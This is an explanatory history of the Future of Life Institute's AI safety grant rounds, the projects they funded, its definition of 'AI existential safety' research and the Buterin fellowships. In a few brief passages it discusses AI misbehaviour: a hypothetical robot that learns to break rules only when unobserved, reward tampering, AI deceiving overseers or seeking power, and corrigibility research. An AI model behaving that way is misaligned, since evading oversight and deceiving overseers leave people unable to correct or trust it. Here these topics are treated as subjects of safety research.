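Two other grants dealt with professional conduct. Michael Wooldridge and two Oxford colleagues received $125,000 to start developing a code of ethics for AI research, using medicine as a model. One weakness of the comparison is that AI research has no equivalent of the medical regulators that can stop doctors from practising. Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for the Hastings Center workshops. The first, in April 2016, brought together 25 people, including representatives of the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic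 Forum.

### Governance and races in 2018

Allan Dafoe received $276,000 in 2018 for research on governing advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, he planned to study Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify international agreements, and technical features of AI that might affect how states respond to it. These topics were narrower than FLI's 2015 questions and easier to answer. To support his case, Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. This was almost certainly the AI Impacts survey he had co-written.

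Dafoe led the governance programme at FHI that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The programme was already under way when FLI made its award, and the grant helped it grow. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, so it survived FHI's closure. It has since trained fellows and worked with organisations such as the British Foreign Policy Group on Britain's position in AI.

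The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model a race to build powerful AI. He used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies do well. Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues published their main model in 2020 as *To Regulate or Not*. In it, each team can take safety precautions or skip them to move faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

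Suppose that two teams compete for a prize of 100, that careful work takes ten years and careless work five, and that precautions cost nothing except time. Each team's average gain per year, before allowing for disaster, is then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is careful** | 5 | 0 |
| **Team is careless** | 20 | 10 |

The chance of disaster, p, reduces a careless team's gains to 20(1 − p) or 10(1 − p), depending on whether its rival is careful or careless. Two careful teams do better than two careless ones if p is above 50 per cent. But a team that is equally likely to meet either kind of rival averages 2.5 by being careful and 15(1 − p) by being careless. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if p is above about 83 per cent. Between these two levels, both teams would gain from a safety agreement, but carelessness tends to spread.

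When the risk of disaster, p, is below 50 per cent, the teams do better by moving fast, and a rule that forced them to be careful would delay the benefits of the technology. Han and colleagues therefore warned against regulating every race in the same way. However, the calculation counts only the teams' own gains and losses. If a disaster would also harm everyone else, precautions could be worthwhile at a much lower risk. A regulator would also have to estimate p to know whether a race was above or below the threshold.

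The economist James Miller received $78,289 to write a guide for AGI researchers on utility functions. He planned to examine the theory that machines with very different goals would seek similar resources, and to consider goals that economists rarely study, such as ones a machine could rewrite.

### Open Philanthropy's doubts

About 18 months after the 2015 projects began, Open Philanthropy briefly reviewed the six it classed as policy or strategy, without naming them. It thought it probably would not have funded them itself and that at least some would have happened anyway, but it had low confidence in this view.

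In August 2015 it had been more positive, telling GiveWell readers that it was glad to see general forecasting among the winners and welcomed the variety of approaches, because nobody yet knew which would matter. It also funded AI Impacts and FHI itself, though that doesn't necessarily mean it admired all their projects.

Its doubts seem reasonable for the centre grant, which made up most of the policy money and went to two existing institutes. They are harder to accept for AI Impacts, which received 0.7 per cent of the round's money and produced a survey that researchers were still repeating seven years later.

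## The 2018 round: research on artificial general intelligence only

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its second grant competition on 20 December 2017. It told applicants that AI safety had gained many institutions, research groups and possible funders since the first round in 2015, but that many of them worked on present-day machine learning and its near future. Relatively little money went to the problems that would matter if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so FLI restricted the new round to those problems. In FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), Tegmark described the aim as "adding momentum to AGI safety".

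This account was only partly right, because long-term research had other funders by 2018, and the largest was much richer than FLI. Open Philanthropy had given Russell's Berkeley centre $5.6 million in 2016, nearly three times what FLI spent on the whole 2018 round. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* records another $1,245,000 in May 2018, under a programme on the risks of advanced AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, two smaller funders also increased their grantmaking that year.

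### The call and its 17 topics

A proposal had to concern AGI directly or explain why the work was a "necessary stepping stone" towards making it safe and beneficial. This wording was much stricter than in 2015, when near-term research only had to be a likely and important first step. Taken literally, "necessary" would exclude almost everything, because nobody could show that safe AGI was impossible without one particular project, so the reviewers must have read it loosely.

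FLI offered roughly $50,000 to $400,000 per project for up to three years, and it did not offer centre grants. It gave credit for involving researchers outside North America and Europe, though nine of the ten winners worked on those two continents.

The biggest change was a list of topics that would get special consideration. FLI had asked technical safety researchers for suggestions and condensed them into 17 topics. Many of the topics in its *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) came from MIRI's agenda or from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning. Three of that paper's six authors had taken part in FLI's first round, Dario Amodei as a reviewer and Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt as grant winners.

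FLI did not sort the topics. Under the four headings of 2015, they would fall roughly like this:

| 2015 heading | Topics on the 2018 list |
|---|---|
| Validity | Learning rewards from limited human input; avoiding manipulation traps; tying objectives to the real state of the world; tests with several agents; tests of ethical behaviour; inferring how people deliberate; philosophical reasoning; Goodhart's law; formal robustness criteria; combining different people's preferences |
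| Control | Measuring side effects; interpretability; explaining decisions while making them; corrigibility |
| Verification | Subagents whose values drift |
| Security | None |
| Outside the four | Unknown unknowns; races to build AI |

Several of these questions were more precise than anything in the priorities document. One concerned *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The Future of Life Institute asked whether a recent list of four mechanisms behind the law was complete. The mildest mechanism is purely statistical. Suppose a system rates thousands of plans, and half the variation in its ratings is error. If the winning plan scores 30 points above average, its real value is probably only about 15 points above, because picking the highest rating partly selects for errors that raised it. In the worst case, an adversary deliberately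 makes the measure misleading.

FLI asked whether corrigible systems, meaning those that accept correction, form a "basin of attraction" around acceptable goals. If they do, a machine with roughly the right objective would let people improve it, and each correction would bring it closer to the right one, so designers would not need to get the objective exactly right at the first attempt.

### The 2017 landscape

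Richard Mallah kept all four old headings in FLI's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, which he compiled for a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. He renamed validity "validation" and added a fifth heading, "foundations", for decision theory and other abstract work that the priorities document had mostly put under validity. Validation still filled about 19 of the 34 pages of topics. He cited at least 486 works, about five times as many as the priorities document.

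The categories also still overlapped. Mallah discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning under both validation and control, and self-modification under both foundations and verification. He also moved the topic of limiting a system's impact from control to validation.

The 2018 list was more useful to a researcher choosing a project, because it contained questions instead of areas. But the headings make gaps easier to see, such as the absence of anything on intruders or stolen systems from the 2018 list. The headings have also lasted. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still has sections on validation, verification and control.

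### 181 teams and ten grants

In 2018, 181 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for a total of $47 million. About one in 18 received a grant, compared with one in eight in 2015, and FLI awarded about 4% of the money requested. The average request fell from about $350,000 in 2015 to about $260,000.

Conn listed $2,000,036 in awards. Seven technical projects received $1,421,000 of this, or 71 per cent, close to the 70 per cent FLI had expected. The other three awards went to Dafoe, to Han, and to James Miller for a guide to utility functions. Counting Miller's guide as technical would raise the technical share to 75 per cent.

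| Lead investigator | Institution | Grant | Subject | AGI named in abstract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | $276,000 | Controlling idealised agents | Yes |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $250,000 | Learning varied human preferences | No |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | $225,000 | Splitting questions into parts | Yes |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Cambridge and Valencia | $220,000 | Generality and risk | Yes |
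| Peter Stone | Texas | $200,000 | Unfamiliar teammates and moral feedback | No |
| Josh Tenenbaum | MIT | $150,000 | How people cooperate | No |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | $100,000 | Learning preferences from groups | No |

The Future of Life Institute's page for the round describes the plans but not the results, so the best evidence of what the grants produced is in the acknowledgements of later papers.

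### Cooks who cannot talk

Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, proposed to study how people coordinate with partners they have never met and to build programs that do the same. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges FLI funding but does not specify the grant. Its subject and date fit Tenenbaum's grant, although one co-author, David Parkes, had held an FLI grant from 2015.

The team built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two or three simulated cooks move around a grid, chop vegetables, put them on a plate and deliver the dish. They see everything but cannot communicate. Each cook has to work out what the others are doing, then decide whether to help with the same job or start another.

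The team's method, *Bayesian Delegation*, gives each cook a list of plans, where a plan assigns a job to everyone. With two cooks and two jobs there are four plans, including two in which both cooks share a job. The cook rules out jobs that nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole, and gives more weight to plans that are quick to finish. After every move it updates the odds:

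P(plan | moves so far) ∝ P(plan) × the product, over all moves, of exp(β × Q)

Q measures how much a move helps with the job that the plan gives to that cook. β is the cook's confidence that the others are competent. If β is 0, the cook assumes that everyone moves at random, and so learns nothing from their moves. If β is 1, and Q for someone chopping lettuce is 2 points higher for a step towards the lettuce than for a step away, the cook assumes that person is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to step towards it as away.

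Suppose all four plans start at 25 per cent, and a cook assigned to a vegetable is seven times as likely to step towards it as a cook assigned to the other one. Ann steps towards the tomato and Bob towards the lettuce. The probability of the plan "Ann tomato, Bob lettuce" rises to 77 per cent, then to 96 per cent after each takes a second step the same way.

The cook then acts on the most likely plan. If the others have different jobs, it predicts their movements and plans around them. If it shares a job, it works out the best joint moves as if one controller were directing everyone involved, then carries out its own part. In this way, the cooks learned to pass food across a counter that neither could cross, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

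Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, running each 20 times with a limit of 100 steps:

| Method | Difference from Bayesian Delegation | Average steps, two cooks | Average steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed beliefs | Never updates the odds | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform priors | Starts with equal odds | 50.4 | 56.8 |
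| Greedy | Ignores the other cooks' jobs | 71.1 | 75.9 |
| Divide and conquer | Never shares a job | 71.6 | 67.2 |

The method performed best, but with two cooks it was only 2.3 steps faster than the version that never updates its starting odds, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from sensible starting odds. Inferring the others' intentions mattered more with three cooks, where the difference grew to 6.8 steps.

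The researchers also paired each kind of cook with every other kind, the test closest to Tenenbaum's proposal. A Bayesian cook with a greedy partner took 58.9 steps, far fewer than two greedy cooks took. But averaged over all unfamiliar partners, the Bayesian cook took 48.3 steps, practically the same as the 48.8 for a cook that started with equal odds.

Forty-five people watched six scenes and judged what each cook was trying to do, and Bayesian Delegation matched their average judgments better than the simpler methods did. This is decent evidence that people reason in a similar way about others' intentions, but weaker evidence that the program would make a good partner for a person, because no one cooked with it.

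Wang and colleagues noted that a cook cannot tell when its own part of a shared job is over. They also expected larger groups to need conventions or a hierarchy, because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. With five available jobs, three cooks have 125 possible plans and ten cooks have almost 10 million. Tenenbaum's grant was for "Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation", but the cooks all receive the same reward, so they never have to divide anything fairly.

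### Teammates, passengers and drivers

Stone's project started from the same problem, which researchers call *ad hoc teamwork*. He had co-written a 2010 paper that set out the problem. He now planned to add moral feedback by adapting TAMER, a method in which people train a machine by approving or disapproving of what it does. Human teammates would be able to object to immoral actions, and the machine would develop an "inner-conscience".

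Whether the penalty works depends on how often people notice. Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 points by pushing through a queue and loses 15 whenever a teammate objects. If teammates notice and object half the time, the expected penalty is 7.5 points, which is less than the gain, so a robot that only adds up its points will keep pushing in. It might also learn to push in only when nobody is looking.

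Sadigh wanted to learn what people prefer by asking them to compare options. Learning methods often assume that everybody wants the same thing, but some passengers in a self-driving car like speed and others like caution, so Sadigh proposed to learn a mixture of preferences. If 40 per cent of passengers are cautious, and people choose according to type 90 per cent of the time, one cautious choice raises the chance that a passenger is cautious to 86 per cent, and a second raises it to 98 per cent. A system that pooled all the answers would keep driving a little too fast for cautious passengers. Sadigh's title includes the word "verification", but her abstract covers testing how robust the learned models are and does not mention formal proof.

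Ermon extended inverse reinforcement learning from one person to several. Behaviour is harder to interpret when people interact, because what each person does depends on what they expect others to do. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. A driver who values crossing first at 5 points and a collision at −100 should wait if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the other driver won't. An observer who sees her wait cannot tell whether she was in no hurry or thought the other driver might not wait.

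Less than a year after the grants began, Ermon's group published *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which closely matches his plan. In adversarial methods, one program learns to tell real behaviour from a machine's imitation, and its judgments serve as a reward for better imitation. Ermon had already helped develop an adversarial method for single agents. Researchers were still working out which rewards could explain a group's behaviour when *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2024.

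### Splitting a question into parts

Evans's second FLI grant was for studying a fuller version of Christiano's idea that people could supervise each AI system with help from the previous one. *Iterated distillation and amplification* repeats two steps:

1. A person answers hard questions by splitting them up and giving the parts to the current AI system. This makes the person slower but more capable.
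2. Engineers train a new system to give the same answers quickly. The person then uses it in the next round.

If the person splits every question into five, six rounds correspond to a tree of 19,531 questions. Someone who spent ten minutes on each would need more than a year and a half of full-time work, but the trained system should answer almost at once.

The method depends on whether small, mostly separate steps can add up to sophisticated reasoning, an idea called *factored cognition*. Machines in 2018 were too weak for a direct test, so Evans planned to have people play the part of the AI, each working on only a piece of the problem. If people could not solve problems this way, there would be little point in training machines to do so.

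Success with people would be weaker evidence, because training adds errors. If an answer needs 100 steps and each is right 99 per cent of the time, there is only a 37 per cent chance that every step is right, though other steps might correct the mistakes. Some problems may also require a single mind to understand the whole problem.

### Idealised agents

Hutter and Dafoe each received $276,000, the largest award. Hutter's theory of *universal AI* describes a perfect learner with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The learner chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all these programs.

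Mallah thought the theory might be most useful for finding the limits of what any agent could do. That is also a good reason to study control with it, because if a method fails for the ideal learner, a shortage of computing power is not the cause.

Hutter listed the theory's shortcomings: the learner does not model itself reliably, it is alone in its world, it explores without regard to safety, and nobody knows how to give it goals that match human values. The self-modelling problem arises because the theory places the learner outside the world it exchanges messages with, so the learner cannot properly represent the possibility that something in that world might damage or alter the computer it runs on.

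His group was already studying these questions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) had surveyed the field two months before the award. The next year, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presented a design for an agent that should eventually have no reason to seek power. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and values only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing from what happens outside afterwards. The word "asymptotically" matters because the agent might still be dangerous while it is learning how its world works.

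The paper closely matches the grant's subject, but its acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy and the Australian Research Council, not FLI. The group continued the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

### Is a more general machine more dangerous?

Hernández-Orallo questioned the round's central term, AGI. FLI had defined it as a system that could outperform people at everything, which combines a system's capability with its generality. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* confirms that FLI funded his project and describes the project's main question as whether greater generality also means greater risk.

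Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues developed a measure that separates a system's generality from its capability. Suppose two systems each solve 50 of 100 tasks. One solves the 50 easiest, while the other solves half the tasks at every level of difficulty. They are equally capable, but the first is more general because it handles every task up to a certain difficulty. It may also be safer, since its users know when to stop relying on it.

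Burden and Hernández-Orallo, in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, treated generality, capability and control as quantities to study together, instead of drawing a sharp line between ordinary AI and AGI. This line of research stayed relevant because large language models arrived without any clear moment at which AI became general, and engineers needed ways to describe systems between the two. In 2024 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more instructable language models had become less reliable.

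### What the AGI condition changed

The AGI-only condition seems to have affected FLI's choice of projects more than the research. Evans, Hutter and Hernández-Orallo received $721,000 for work on questions that make little sense without AGI or something close to it. The other four technical projects, which concern robots, cars and teams, received $700,000. Their abstracts never mention AGI, and the proposals could have competed in the 2015 round with little rewriting.

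Sadigh's abstract, for instance, is about robot arms and self-driving cars, whereas her statement in Conn's announcement refers to "algorithms for AGIs". This is not dishonest, since a machine that cannot tell a nervous passenger from an impatient one is unlikely to become a safe AGI. But much ordinary research on robots and people would qualify for the round on the same grounds.

Even the three projects that were plainly about AGI continued earlier work. Hutter had spent a decade on universal AI, Hernández-Orallo had published a book on measuring intelligence in 2017, and Evans had already turned to Christiano's ideas. FLI's condition helped it find people already interested in AGI, and there is little sign that the condition drew in anyone else.

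The restriction to artificial general intelligence probably kept some subjects out. No 2018 grant went to computer security, proofs about software, autonomous weapons or the labour market. With only ten grants in the round, some of these gaps could be due to chance, since only one of the 37 grants in 2015 was for security. The restriction is a more likely explanation for the lack of work on the labour market and weapons.

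The cooking paper also fits poorly with FLI's wish to support research that conventional funders would not. Wang and colleagues thanked six funders, including DARPA and a centre funded by the National Science Foundation.

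## The definition of "AI existential safety" research

In 2018, FLI asked applicants how their research would help make AGI safe. When it launched its fellowships in 2021, it asked whether their research could help prevent an existential catastrophe caused by any kind of AI, and it called such work "AI existential safety" research.

FLI defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for instance by causing human extinction. A disaster that killed a million people would not count if humanity recovered, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship might, even if everyone survived.

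### What qualifies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers two kinds of work. One is analysis of the most probable ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which research could reduce the risk. FLI gives two examples:

- listing technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce the risk, or arguing that an existing list is misguided;
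- specifying properties that make an AI system more or less likely to cause a catastrophe, and finding ways to measure them.

A student could therefore qualify by arguing that much of the field was working on the wrong problems.

The other kind is technical research that could, if successful, help humanity reduce the risk "to extremely low levels". FLI's examples are:

- interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and verification, as far as they help show whether a system could cause a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations;
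- objectives that give a system no reason to deceive its overseers or gather large amounts of resources;
- formal theories of advanced AI, as far as they help predict or prevent a catastrophe;
- protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks, a subject missing from the 2018 list of topics;
- solving problems that the analysis has identified, or building benchmarks for them.

FLI gives no figure for "extremely low". A single project could hardly reduce the risk that far, but it only has to help do so. Suppose there are ten independent dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Research that eliminates one of them helps by reducing the total risk from 9.6 per cent to 8.6 per cent, although that is still high.

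Research on preventing smaller harms, such as car crashes or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, does not automatically qualify. Neither does research that makes AI more capable in general. Either kind can qualify as part of a "coherent plan" for applying the results to existential risk. According to Granted AI, a grants directory that reproduces FLI's 2025 call, every applicant had to explain why the proposed research would reduce the risk.

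The main wording has stayed the same since 2021, though the versions differ slightly. *Technical PhD Fellowships* calls work on smaller catastrophes valuable but "simply outside the scope of this fellowship". The 2023 text and *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* omit this statement.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) summarised the definition more loosely, as "things that are aimed at reducing existential risk from AI". Under that wording, a student's irrelevant project would qualify if the student intended it to reduce the risk. It would not qualify under FLI's definition, which depends on what the research could achieve.

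### Where the term came from

Andrew Critch, who had moved from MIRI to Russell's centre at Berkeley, and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, argued for treating existential safety as a separate subject. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They thought this was partly because researchers tended to explain relevant work through smaller, more concrete safety problems.

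"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" focuses on extinction because survival is a fairly concrete goal that most people share. FLI's definition is broader and includes other permanent losses of humanity's potential.

Critch and Krueger gave three reasons for distinguishing existential safety from AI safety in general:

- The AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, although they could already kill individuals.
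- Safety methods for those systems might help later, but only if they also worked on much more powerful AI. Methods that did not would create a false sense of security.
- Problems that people rarely classed as safety, such as fairness and accountability, could become matters of survival once AI affected whole societies.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* also does not make AGI or superintelligence a condition of danger. It uses the term *prepotent* for AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. Such AI need not be good at everything, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the animal's immune system can respond. An unstoppable change to the planet could easily make it uninhabitable for people, because they need particular air, temperatures and food, whereas machines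 can already work on Mars. If this is right, FLI's 2018 condition could have excluded research on some of the most dangerous systems.

### Why alignment was not enough

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) also separated existential safety from alignment, which it defined as getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. Most alignment research concerned one system and one person, but Critch expected the hardest dangers to come from many systems and many people.

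For example, suppose 100 companies each own an AI system that fishes exactly as its owner wants. Every year, each system catches 2 per cent of the number of fish that the sea can replace in that time. Together they catch fish twice as fast as the sea can replace them, although every system is aligned with its owner.

Ordinary reliability is also inadequate when AI systems perform very many operations. Critch imagined them performing a million, such as making an important decision or upgrading another system, any of which might cause a disaster. For people to be even 55 per cent sure of avoiding one, each operation would have to be about 99.99994 per cent safe.

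Critch went further and argued that progress on alignment was generally unhelpful to existential safety, because it would speed up the release of powerful AI and leave less time for international treaties. Paul Christiano replied that this overlooked how alignment would directly reduce the risk of highly capable systems trying to do things nobody wants, by letting developers control what their systems try to do. Aligned systems might also help people negotiate agreements.

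Critch answered that making every individual more powerful could still make society less stable. He wanted systems that outsiders could understand and see were fair, and he mentioned an existential risk of less than 3 per cent or less than 1 per cent as tolerable. Christiano's argument is stronger when the danger is a machine that disobeys its owner, and Critch's is stronger when many obedient systems cause harm together, as a hundred fishing fleets could by overfishing.

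FLI very probably took the term from this work. It interviewed Critch on its podcast about the difference between safety and existential safety, and Daniel Filan, who had commented on Critch's post, was on the FLI grants team that announced the new programme. But FLI's examples don't include harm from many systems that each obey their owners, which was one of Critch's main reasons for separating existential safety from alignment.

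Other researchers also adopted the term. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the subject, used Critch's definition almost word for word: preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction.

### Four borderline proposals

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call was much broader, as it was open to any project on making AI more robust or beneficial. The table compares how four invented proposals would probably have fared. It also gives Critch's 2020 scores, which he called entirely subjective, for how much each research area helps existential safety.

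| Proposal | 2015 call | Definition since 2021 | Critch's score for the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an image classifier reliable in fog | Eligible, under validity | Only with a plan linking it to existential risk | 1/10 |
| Audit reoffending software for racial bias | Eligible, but low priority | Only with such a plan | 6/10 |
| Work out how a small neural network adds numbers | Eligible, probably under control | Yes, if the method could help with dangerous systems | 8/10 |
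| Design a treaty limiting the training of powerful AI | Eligible, under policy | Probably not | None |

**The image classifier** would have been a natural candidate for a grant in 2015, when FLI funded Fuxin Li's work on the mistakes of image-recognition networks. Under the newer definition, preventing crashes in fog would not be enough to qualify. The applicant could propose a general way to predict when a system will behave dangerously in new conditions, with fog as a simple first test. The proposal would be much weaker if the method depended on features specific to photographs.

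The fairness audit would have met the 2015 test of making AI more beneficial, but it would have had low priority because it studied a present-day problem and ordinary funders might have supported it. Since 2021, an applicant would have needed a longer argument for it, perhaps saying that the audit would develop ways for outsiders to check powerful systems.

Critch similarly argued that fairness research made computer scientists think about society as a whole and showed governments that companies could meet their demands. He also noted that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. Filan objected that public demands on companies are often unjust or ineffective. For instance, established companies may persuade a regulator to adopt rules that mainly keep out competitors, so a fairness audit could help a government enforce bad rules as well as good ones.

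**The small network** is the easiest of the four to defend. Researchers can explain a small network completely and then check whether the explanation predicts the network's answers to new sums. FLI mentions interpretability by name, but only as far as it helps people judge whether a system could cause a catastrophe. The applicant would have to explain why a method that works on a few hundred connections might work on billions.

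**The treaty** might reduce existential risk more than the other three projects together, but it fits the definition worst. It is not technical research, and FLI's analytical category covers which *research* could reduce the risk, not which laws could. A student could make the project fit by studying how inspectors might detect secret training runs, which is a technical problem. In 2015 the treaty would have suited a policy centre or a smaller project on making AI beneficial. FLI later funded such work separately. A call listed on fundsforNGOs, with a deadline of 1 March 2024, sought designs for global institutions to govern AGI.

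### Judging relevance in advance

A funder that defines a field by the outcome it should prevent does not have to change the definition when researchers invent a new kind of AI. The 2015 priorities document, by contrast, was of little use to people working on deep learning. Defining the field this way also requires applicants to explain how their work would help, which makes it harder to relabel existing work as safety research.

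It also directs money to work that others neglect. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop their cars from crashing, but a person who pays to reduce the risk of extinction gets almost none of the benefit. Gilgallon (2021) gave this neglect as FLI's reason for the programme in the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, writing that existential risks received "remarkably little funding and attention relative to their importance".

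If no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether a particular thesis helped prevent it, so reviewers have to rely on the applicant's argument. Disagreements about each step of that argument can compound. Suppose a project will reduce the risk only if five independent things go right. A reviewer who gives each an 80 per cent chance will put the chance of success at about 33 per cent, while one who gives each a 20 per cent chance will put it at about 0.03 per cent, roughly a thousand times lower.

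Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether robustness research makes products safer. Critch assumed that companies release a product when it is reliable enough. If the threshold is 99 per cent, better research only helps them reach it sooner, and the product is no safer at release. Christiano thought companies would weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability and speed scores add up to 150. Without the research, it might release one that scores 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. If research adds 10 points to reliability, it can release the system at 90 and 60, so people get a slower but safer product.

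Christiano also pointed out that Critch's problem of a million safe operations was largely a robustness problem, because people can test a system only before conditions change. Critch had accepted the connection, but he valued robustness research mainly for what it could teach existential safety researchers.

Their disagreement matters for judging FLI's earlier grants. Critch gave 1 out of 10 to both robustness in unfamiliar conditions and learning people's preferences. Projects on those two subjects had received $1.4 million in 2015, about 21 per cent of the round. However, he listed the main paper from Russell's grant as a good example of human-robot interaction, which he scored at 6. The same paper could also belong to an area he scored at 1, so the scores are a poor guide to individual projects.

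### Does the framing shut people out?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) criticised the growing tendency to treat AI safety as mainly about existential risk. They feared that this would exclude researchers who cared about safety for other reasons and mislead the public about the field, and that it might turn people who doubted the predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general.

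To find out what safety researchers studied, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, including the published version of FLI's priorities document and the main paper from Russell's 2015 grant. The two searches produced 2,666 and 117 papers, and they kept 383 after screening.

They sorted these by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, followed by poor monitoring of AI systems and badly specified systems. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included work on corrigibility, self-modification and machines that tamper with their own rewards, along with the few papers directly about existential risk. Overall, they concluded that AI safety was a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

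The review is good evidence that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about the proportions, because the search terms included "robust", a very common word in machine learning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledged that they had left out many preprints and the online forums where people often discuss existential risk. Counting papers also cannot show that the existential framing drives people away, since that would require asking them.

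FLI's history gives their worry some support. Its 2015 open letter used much milder wording and attracted a wide range of signatories. A letter about existential safety would probably have attracted fewer mainstream researchers.

Critch had answered part of this criticism in 2020. He agreed that "AI safety" should keep its broad meaning, partly because many people could unite around it as a goal. He saw this as a reason to give existential safety its own name, so that people who came to discuss self-driving cars would not end up in a discussion about extinction. FLI follows this advice by using the narrower name, and its statement that other safety work is valuable also helps answer the criticism.

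A separate name does not fund the excluded research, but a funder with limited money has to exclude some work. There is also a good reason not to rely entirely on ordinary safety engineering. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves wanted research on existential risk to continue, and noted that corrigibility and resistance to attack matter for both present and future systems.

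FLI has not always kept to the narrow meaning itself. Its *AI Existential Safety Membership Community* invites AI researchers who want any future AGI to be "safe and beneficial", a goal that almost any 2015 grant applicant could have shared.

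## The Buterin fellowships: funding people instead of projects

FLI wrote its definition of AI existential safety research for the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships, which pay for a young researcher's doctorate or the first few years after it. In 2015 and 2018, FLI had mostly chosen projects, many of them led by established academics. The fellowships let it choose people near the start of their careers, who could then change their plans as the field changed.

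### Buterin's gift

The developers of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu had given Buterin a large quantity of their tokens, and in 2021 he donated some of them to FLI. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values his donation at $665.8 million but puts FLI's total revenue for 2021 at $549.5 million. The lower figure is probably closer to what the tokens sold for, because selling so many at once pushes down their price.

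FLI set aside $25 million, about 4 or 5 per cent of Buterin's gift, for a multi-year grant programme. According to InfluenceWatch, most of the gift became an endowment. FLI's accounts show that it gave $372.7 million to charitable organisations in 2022 but only $9.9 million in 2023, so most of the 2022 sum was probably a transfer to related organisations that would hold the endowment. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million from one of these, the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. That was 99 per cent of FLI's revenue for the year, so the later calls that FLI paid for from its "own funds" very probably depended on Buterin's tokens too.

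The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. When FLI announced the first fellows in July 2022, Buterin thanked the Shiba Inu community, "whose cryptocurrency made these fellowships possible" (CoinDesk, 2022).

By 2026 Buterin had become more critical of FLI. In a public statement reported by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he supported some of its recent work but questioned its move towards cultural and political campaigning. He feared that politically enforced restrictions meant to prevent biological attacks could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI. He preferred to develop defensive technology that anyone could use, such as secure hardware and systems for detecting pandemics. Technical fellowships are much closer to this approach than lobbying, so his criticism applies to them less than to most of what FLI now does.

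### What fellows receive

In 2021, the Future of Life Institute announced plans for "Shiba Inu Grants" to fund projects and "Buterin Fellowships" to fund people. It thought the fellowships might also pay for summer programmes for high school pupils and internships for undergraduates, but its current list of fellowships includes neither.

| | PhD fellowship | Postdoctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|
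| Length | Five years, with possible extension | Three years, renewed annually after a progress report |
| Stipend in the US, UK and Canada | $40,000 a year, plus tuition and fees | $80,000 a year |
| Fund for travel, computing and other research costs | $10,000 a year | Up to $10,000 |

Elsewhere, FLI adjusts the stipend to local conditions. A doctoral fellowship costs $250,000 over five years before tuition, while the average project grant in 2015 was about $150,000. A fellowship fully funds a student, which many of the 2015 grants were probably too small to do.

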